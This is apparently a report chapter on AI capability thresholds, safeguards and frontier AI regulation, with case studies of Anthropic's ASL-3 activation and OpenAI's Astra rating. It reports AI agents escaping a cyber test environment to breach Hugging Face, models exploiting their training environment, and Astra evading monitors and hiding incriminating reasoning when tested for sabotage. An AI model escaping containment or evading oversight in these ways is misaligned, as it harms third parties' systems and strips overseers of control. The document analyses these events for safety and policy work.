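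The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports the experts' estimates of how safeguards would change the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median risk estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Estimates like these can help a developer choose between safeguards, which a trend line can't do.

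People may answer a hypothetical question differently once the hypothesis comes true, though. AI matched the virologists in April 2025. In a later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028, and the median answer was still 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because this was a different group and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. But if the experts' earlier reasoning had been widely shared, the later figure should have been closer to 1.5 percent.

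The third approach, following a threat model step by step, shows which abilities to watch. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final action against the target. Experts estimated the cost of each phase, and Google estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate.

Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $600,000 for finding and exploiting software flaws and $50,000 for reconnaissance. A model that halves the cost of finding and exploiting flaws saves the attacker $300,000, while one that makes reconnaissance free saves only $50,000. The developer should therefore track progress on finding and exploiting flaws most closely.

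*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies similar reasoning to biology, converting test results into estimates of risk. It suggests that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, an assumption that heavily affects the estimate but has little to do with AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) gave similar median estimates, though all the forecasts were very uncertain.

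A threat model alone does not give a forecast date. It works best together with a trend, once the developer has identified the step that stops most attackers and has a test that measures models' progress on that step.

### Forecasts that have come due

In the table, "too late" means AI reached the stated ability before the forecast date, and "too early" means the forecasters expected more from AI than it achieved.

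| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Its framework would be in place by early 2025, "well before these risks materialize" | A model reached the cyberattack alert in spring 2025, but none had reached that critical level by November | Right, with little time to spare |
| Williams and colleagues' survey, before April 2025 | Most participants: AI would match top virologists on the written test after 2030 | OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025 | More than five years too late |
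| Anthropic's chief executive, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's own new code in May 2026 | Too early |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Its coming models would reach High in biology | It treated a model as High in July 2025 | Right, but OpenAI made the decision itself |
| Parry and colleagues' survey, 2025 | 27% of novices with AI would complete three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% did | Too early |
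| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI said it had one that month | On time, by its own account |

Google DeepMind's forecast was closer than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 9 May, only months after the framework was due to be in place.

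On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, though its current model, o3, remained below that level. It gave its first High rating 29 days later, on 17 July, to ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can carry out tasks on a computer, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reports. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* describes the rating as a precaution, and OpenAI described GPT-5's High rating the same way the following month.

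The new system received this rating although it performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*. The June warning was therefore closer to advance notice of a decision than to a scientific prediction. It was still useful because it accompanied early preparation. OpenAI had already put first versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models, which let it improve the technical systems and fix problems with human review before it depended on them. It was also testing models during training to get an early indication of what they could do.

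The forecasts in the two surveys were wrong in opposite directions, although both surveys concerned AI and biology in 2025. Models did well on a written test much sooner than forecasters expected, but they helped beginners with laboratory work less than forecasters expected. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off. Their median forecast was that 40 percent of the novices with AI would succeed, compared with 16 percent among superforecasters.

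Chance alone is unlikely to explain the second error. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 percent, which is less than half the overall median forecast of 27 percent. More likely, forecasters assumed that good advice would carry over into practical skill.

For a developer, this means that an alert based on written tests may come years before experts expect it, while the danger it warns of takes longer to arrive. Alerting too early is safer than alerting too late, but it encourages people to dismiss the next alert. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expected a success rate of only 7 percent with the models of 2026 and 11 percent with those of 2030. There is some reason to doubt that the rise will be so slow, because forecasters had badly misjudged the pace of progress on the virology test.

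Forecasts about automated AI research are harder to score. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by September 2025 at the latest. Eight months after that date, the share at Anthropic was probably still below 90 percent, and the share at ordinary companies was likely lower. Even if the forecast had been correct, it would have been weak evidence of how much AI research as a whole had been automated.

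Companies also report different findings. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. A month later, OpenAI rated a model High for self-improvement. Both findings could be correct, because the companies have different models and definitions. Outsiders will find it just as hard to judge whether OpenAI has met its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, unless the company says beforehand what the system must do and who will decide whether it has done it.

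## Setting safeguards for each level and acting when a model reaches one

Forecasting when a model will cross a threshold helps only if the developer knows which protections to prepare. Some limit what people can get out of a model or what it can do on its own, and others keep its weights from being stolen.

### Limits on use

Google DeepMind's first framework graded limits on use from 0 to 3. Level 0 was the company's ordinary training and filtering. Level 1 added measures aimed at each dangerous capability. At level 2, the company would set a target for how hard the safeguards must be to defeat, and release the model only after testing showed that they met it. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could access the capability, which the company considered an unsolved research problem. Later versions replaced these grades with a safety case.

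OpenAI has no numbered grades. Its framework lists three claims the company could make about malicious users: they cannot get harmful help from the model, monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or only trustworthy people have access. Other claims are about a model that might cause harm by itself, such as that it cannot act alone or that its restricted environment leaves it no means of doing damage. OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework gives no pass marks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment".

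Developers combine several imperfect safeguards, and the protection these provide depends on how often they fail on the same requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyberattack requests designed to get past earlier models' restrictions, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a separate filter catches 95 percent of such requests. If the two safeguards fail independently, about 0.4 percent of requests get past both (8.5 percent × 5 percent). If half the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, the figure rises to about 4 percent. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely.

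An attacker who makes 100 unrelated attempts has about a 35 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the independent case and about a 99 percent chance in the other. Developers therefore also look for suspicious patterns across conversations and suspend accounts.

Tighter limits also block legitimate work. In SecureBio's tests, Astra's safeguards blocked 82.9 percent of the biology requests they were meant to block, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also blocked 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent.

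### Protection of model weights

The usual scale for protecting weights comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It grades security by the attacker that a system could probably withstand:

| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
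| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

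A scale based on attackers fits well with threat models, which also start from an attacker. OpenAI instead lists the security practices it requires at High, such as layered barriers, access only for staff who need it, security staff on call around the clock and outside audits. An auditor can check each item but can't tell from the list whether the weights are safe from a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency.

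### Which capability gets which protection

The table compares the security Google DeepMind recommends for model weights with the responses OpenAI requires. Google DeepMind's biology level comes from its current framework, and its other levels come from the September 2025 version.

| Capability | Google DeepMind: security of weights | OpenAI at High | OpenAI at Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 2+ | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
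| Cyberattacks | 2 | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI research | 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation | Security controls only | The same |

Google DeepMind sets a lower level of security against theft for models that could help with cyberattacks than for models that could automate AI research. Potential victims of cyberattacks can strengthen their defences, partly with AI, so a stolen model should become less dangerous over time. Fixing software flaws would not help against a thief who used a stolen model to build a more dangerous one.

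The argument is weaker in the short run, because a stolen model could do a lot of damage before defenders fixed the flaws it found. RAND's scale also concerns human thieves, but a model that can break into well-protected systems may be able to escape its own test environment. OpenAI's extra requirement for cyberattacks addresses that danger, and applies even if the company never releases the model.

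When any capability reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. By November 2026, it was describing its protections by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* lists isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

### Safety cases

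A safety case is meant to show that safeguards are good enough, which a list of them doesn't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case concerns a system's use in a given context.

A developer might claim that releasing a model will not noticeably increase the number of novices who make a known weapon. To support this, it would have to argue that the model and its filters stop nearly all requests for help, that monitoring catches persistent users before they have learned enough, and that the people likely to want the weights cannot steal them. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A reviewer can look for the weakest claim, or for a single trick that would defeat both the filters and the monitoring. A checklist could miss such a trick, because every safeguard on it might be in place.

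Below a threshold, the developer can argue that the model is safe because it isn't capable of the harm. Once the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to rely on safeguards, which are harder to vouch for because attackers adapt to them.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is an internal Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI publishes a summary, leaving out details that might help attackers.

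In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of ability bring behaviour that nobody predicted. Requiring the documentation before training continues, and not only before release, would cover harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it, as happened at OpenAI two months before the paper.

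### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to be unable to rule out that a model had reached a threshold. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had not used before.

| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Training to refuse dangerous requests | Also filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and rapid fixes |
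| Protection of weights | Against opportunistic thieves | Against sophisticated non-state attackers, with more than 100 security controls |

The new limits on use covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most customers would not notice them. The security controls included two-person authorization for access to the weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Weights are very large files, so this limit gives defenders time to notice a theft.

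One reason for the decision was a trial in which small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and one of 5 times would add significant risk.

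The result was just below the lower mark, but each average had a margin of about 13 percentage points, so the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 times (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 times (76 ÷ 12). Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, but it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed it. It called the activation precautionary and provisional. It also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 could stay at ASL-2.

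The precaution was practical because Anthropic had already built most of what it needed. Early in 2025, it had reported that a version of its filters cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The filters added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in ordinary use and about 24 percent to computing costs. If Opus 4 turned out not to need the safeguards, Anthropic would have wasted some computing power and inconvenienced a few biologists, but leaving them out if they were needed could have helped someone make a weapon.

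Eight days before the activation, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, including some employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before having to meet it. The change also makes ASL-3 fall short of RAND's level 3, which requires protection against insiders.

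### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's decision about Astra in 2026 was harder because the company had not yet specified the safeguards that its framework would require. The decision also came just after a serious accident involving other OpenAI models.

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyberattack tests escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) traces the problem to two months earlier, when models in training discovered how to exploit their training environment. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July.

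According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents also got into systems used by a Modal Labs customer and into a user's account at another service.

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident and asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, which ran to 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The June decision to let the test continue falls outside that period.

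OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all such training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, they apparently needed a reason to stop a test.

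### From the August notice to the Critical rating

Astra was not involved in the breach. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyberattack ability, and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. It also told the US government that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

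On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account, saying it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

Press reports linked the two-week pause to Astra's possible Critical rating. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, and described the pause as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. But in its September account, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after that incident to harden its systems.

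The distinction matters for judging whether capability thresholds change what companies do. The two-week halt seems to have been mainly a response to an accident. The threshold led to the narrower measures of 7 August and was one reason OpenAI held back the largest run, which it restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The tests showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol:

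| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack operations at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

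Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI discounts this result because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another it remembered. OpenAI therefore made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

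The most persuasive evidence was still the browser and operating system break-ins, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not offer it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access and gained full control within 12 hours. Irregular's results set an upper limit on these abilities, since Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber.

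### The conditions of release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but kept its most advanced cyberattack abilities from ordinary users. A small group of testers got access to them first, and vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that require writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, Astra succeeds 2.4 percent of the time with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Vetted users still face limits, as Astra fully completes only 3.5 percent of their requests in a wider set of cyberattack tasks.

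The model applies stricter refusal rules to accounts that OpenAI considers risky. A monitoring system also looks for signs that Astra is acting beyond its instructions, and can pause or end a task. OpenAI warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and acknowledged that the system might miss harmful actions or intervene too late.

Four outside companies tried to get past the safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it has addressed them. The search had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, which gave it an advantage over real attackers.

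The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is more mixed. OpenAI built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In a simulation of internal coding work, however, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8 percent of tasks, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its system card that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

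OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its written reasoning and includes less that would incriminate it. When testers instructed it to evade monitors while carrying out sabotage, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI argues that Astra is less inclined to misbehave, but monitoring is meant to protect against that judgement being wrong.

### What OpenAI had specified in advance

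In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of having reached that level, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra using the old definitions.

| Question | What the framework specified | What OpenAI worked out in August and September 2026 |
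|---|---|---|
| When do safeguards apply? | During development as well as after release | Which internal jobs could continue |
| How strong must they be? | Strong enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk; no Critical standard | Isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, and monitoring of all work with tools |
| Who may use the model internally? | Not specified for Critical | Limited use at first, and only after alignment tests that could block it |
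| When may development resume? | Once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | The large training run restarted when new safety and security requirements were in place |
| Who may use it after release? | Access for trusted users, as one possible safeguard | A small group of testers, then vetted defenders |
| Who decides? | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and company leadership decides | No change |

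The written framework defined the threshold before OpenAI had a commercial reason to define it generously, and established that a dangerous model needs protection before release. But OpenAI has to halt only until a standard exists, so it can end the halt by writing the standard. In the 27 days between the August notice and the release, OpenAI itself devised the safeguards, tested them and judged them sufficient.

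It is also debatable whether OpenAI complied with the instruction to "halt further development". On a strict reading, all work to improve Astra should have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that the rating was not yet confirmed and that the work it allowed to continue already met stricter security rules.

OpenAI is trying to prepare earlier for the Critical level in biology. It is developing four detailed threat scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to discuss which obstacles to test for and which safeguards might be needed.

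### How to judge the release

The case for the release is that the framework led OpenAI to announce an unwelcome finding within a day, delay its most capable model and give up research time. When the August notice came out, Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyberattacks. OpenAI also argues that defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do, and that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

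Critics had identified the main weakness well before Astra existed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and considered its safeguards against misalignment inadequate. Not For Private Gain focuses on who can stop a release. It notes that the board's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to have that power, and calls the events that began with the July breach the most significant test of that arrangement so far.

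The limits on ordinary users are the best-supported part of OpenAI's case, because the company measured their effect and outsiders tried to defeat them. Its case on theft is harder to assess, because OpenAI describes many security measures for Astra but does not say what kind of attacker they could stop. Someone who stole the model would get the abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public.

Containment during development remained a problem too, since another agent's escape led OpenAI to pause training again in September.

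## Writing capability levels into law

OpenAI set the threshold that Astra crossed, judged that Astra had crossed it, and decided when the resulting halt could end. A law can give any of these decisions to a government. But lawmakers first have to define which models are dangerous enough to regulate, and they have done so in four ways.

| Basis for the line | Example | When anyone can apply it | Main weakness |
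|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California | Before training begins | Better methods get more ability out of the same compute |
| Described capability | "Expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon | After testing | Testers can disagree about the result |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | With certainty, only after the harm | Acting earlier requires a forecast |
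| The developer's own levels | Published safety frameworks | When the developer publishes them | A developer can set lenient levels |

Most laws combine these. In California, compute determines which models the law covers, the size of the harm determines which risks count, and each developer writes its own capability levels. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish such frameworks, even though the US government has opposed state regulation and international meetings have moved away from safety.

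### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to establish, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it.

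A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. When the Commission listed the signatories that August, Meta was not among them and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

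The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define systemic risk tiers, which are in effect capability levels. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

Suppose a developer sets three tiers for biology. A model at tier 1 explains textbook science, one at tier 2 could guide a novice to a known weapon, and one at tier 3 could help experts invent a new one. If its best model is at tier 2, the developer must provide:

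- **Safeguards for each tier**, described in general terms, including those it would need at tier 3.
- **Acceptance criteria**, the rules by which it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin for weak elicitation and other sources of error.
- **An estimate of when it will have a tier 3 model**, with its assumptions. A range of dates or a set of probabilities will do, and the developer may draw on surveys and other companies' forecasts.

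The Code lets each developer define its own tiers, so one company's tier 2 may be another's tier 3. But it makes vague definitions harder to maintain, because the Commission's AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model and can question both.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

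### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are now very similar because New York amended its law to follow California's. The legislature's original RAISE bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
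| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | The same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | Similar, with a new office in the state's financial regulator |
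| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law of this type, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

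California counts an event as a catastrophe only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. These definitions explain the figure of 50 deaths in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

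The framework must set out the thresholds that the developer uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The state does not set these thresholds and cannot block a model that crosses one, but it can penalize a large developer for breaking its own published rules. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. It also rewards vague promises, because a company that commits to "halt further development" at a certain level takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "consider additional measures".

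The harm threshold also applies only to a single incident, so 60 separate attacks that each killed one person with a model's help would not reach it. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a June 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left out the words "single incident", so it might have covered this case.

Under the federal draft, an event could also count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm. Under the state laws, most kinds of incident involve death, injury or property loss. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so under California's definition that breach would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

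### Three proposals before Congress

In December 2026, three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were before Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have overridden new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI).

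| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests | What makes a model too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | The government's judgement, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Failure to get approval, which every advanced model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet standards set by the government, or a finding by the Commerce Secretary that release is unacceptably dangerous |

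The sponsors of SAFE released its text on 2 December, and Schiff introduced MONITOR the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE differ most in practice when tests are inconclusive, as they now usually are in biology. If a developer could not rule out that its model would help a novice make a weapon, MONITOR would block the release until somebody approved it. FRONTIER would allow the release unless the government intervened, and without a binding standard the government would have to justify each intervention. Under SAFE, the outcome would depend on how the regulator wrote the standard.

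SAFE would also apply earlier, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. Astra was at that stage for most of August 2026.

SAFE is the only one of the three to deal directly with the pace of progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. SAFE's limits resemble those OpenAI's leaders had proposed in November, except that a regulator would set them. CAISI would face the same problem of finding a measure that companies cannot easily game. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have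 CAISI track how far AI systems do AI research themselves.

The main weakness of SAFE is that most of its provisions would not start until 18 months after it became law. If task length keeps doubling every four months, the rate Anthropic reported, it would grow about 23-fold in that time (2^4.5). Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The exception is an emergency power to halt models, which would apply almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

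Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much higher threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

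The word "imminent" excludes many risks. A model that gave expert teams a tiny chance of killing millions could add a great deal of expected harm, but a court would find it hard to call that risk imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson called the company's proposals "sensible policies".

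### China

China's official guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, grades an AI system's risk by the setting in which it operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A national standards committee published the framework in September 2025. Its five grades run from low to extremely severe. The same model would get a different grade for drafting a small shop's advertisements than for running part of a power grid. In the terms used earlier, these grades are mostly harm levels, with capability as one factor.

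The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. China's binding rules for chatbots require companies to assess and register services they offer to the public, but these rules mostly concern content.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, proposed something closer to the Western companies' thresholds in July 2025. A red line marks an intolerable danger, and a yellow line below it gives early warning. Together they create three zones:

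- **Green:** routine release, with continued monitoring.
- **Yellow:** stronger safeguards and controlled release.
- **Red:** suspension of development, release or both.

Evaluators classify a model by considering its abilities, who might misuse it or how it might cause harm itself, and where it will operate. The yellow line has the same purpose as Google DeepMind's alert threshold, but it also triggers its own safeguards.

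No model reached the red zone in the laboratory's first tests. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The cyberattack result is out of date. The scheme shows that Chinese researchers are willing to name a point at which development should stop, though no Chinese law requires developers to stop there.

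### What government institutes measure

A government that writes its own capability levels needs its own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models' abilities in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and their ability to act independently, usually with access that companies grant voluntarily. It also tests safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but that the expert time needed to find one had risen from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

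The institute mostly publishes trends across many models and doesn't certify that a particular model is above or below a level. CAISI has published evaluations of individual models, particularly Chinese ones. In September 2025 it reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. This result measures safeguards, so a regulator can infer little from it about which capability level the model had reached.

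The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability in August 2026 (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). In September, it had still not released the document (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But if the pass mark is secret too, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats all companies alike.

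### A frontier model under 10^26 operations

In his December post on measuring capabilities, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning. The table shows which legal thresholds three hypothetical models would cross.

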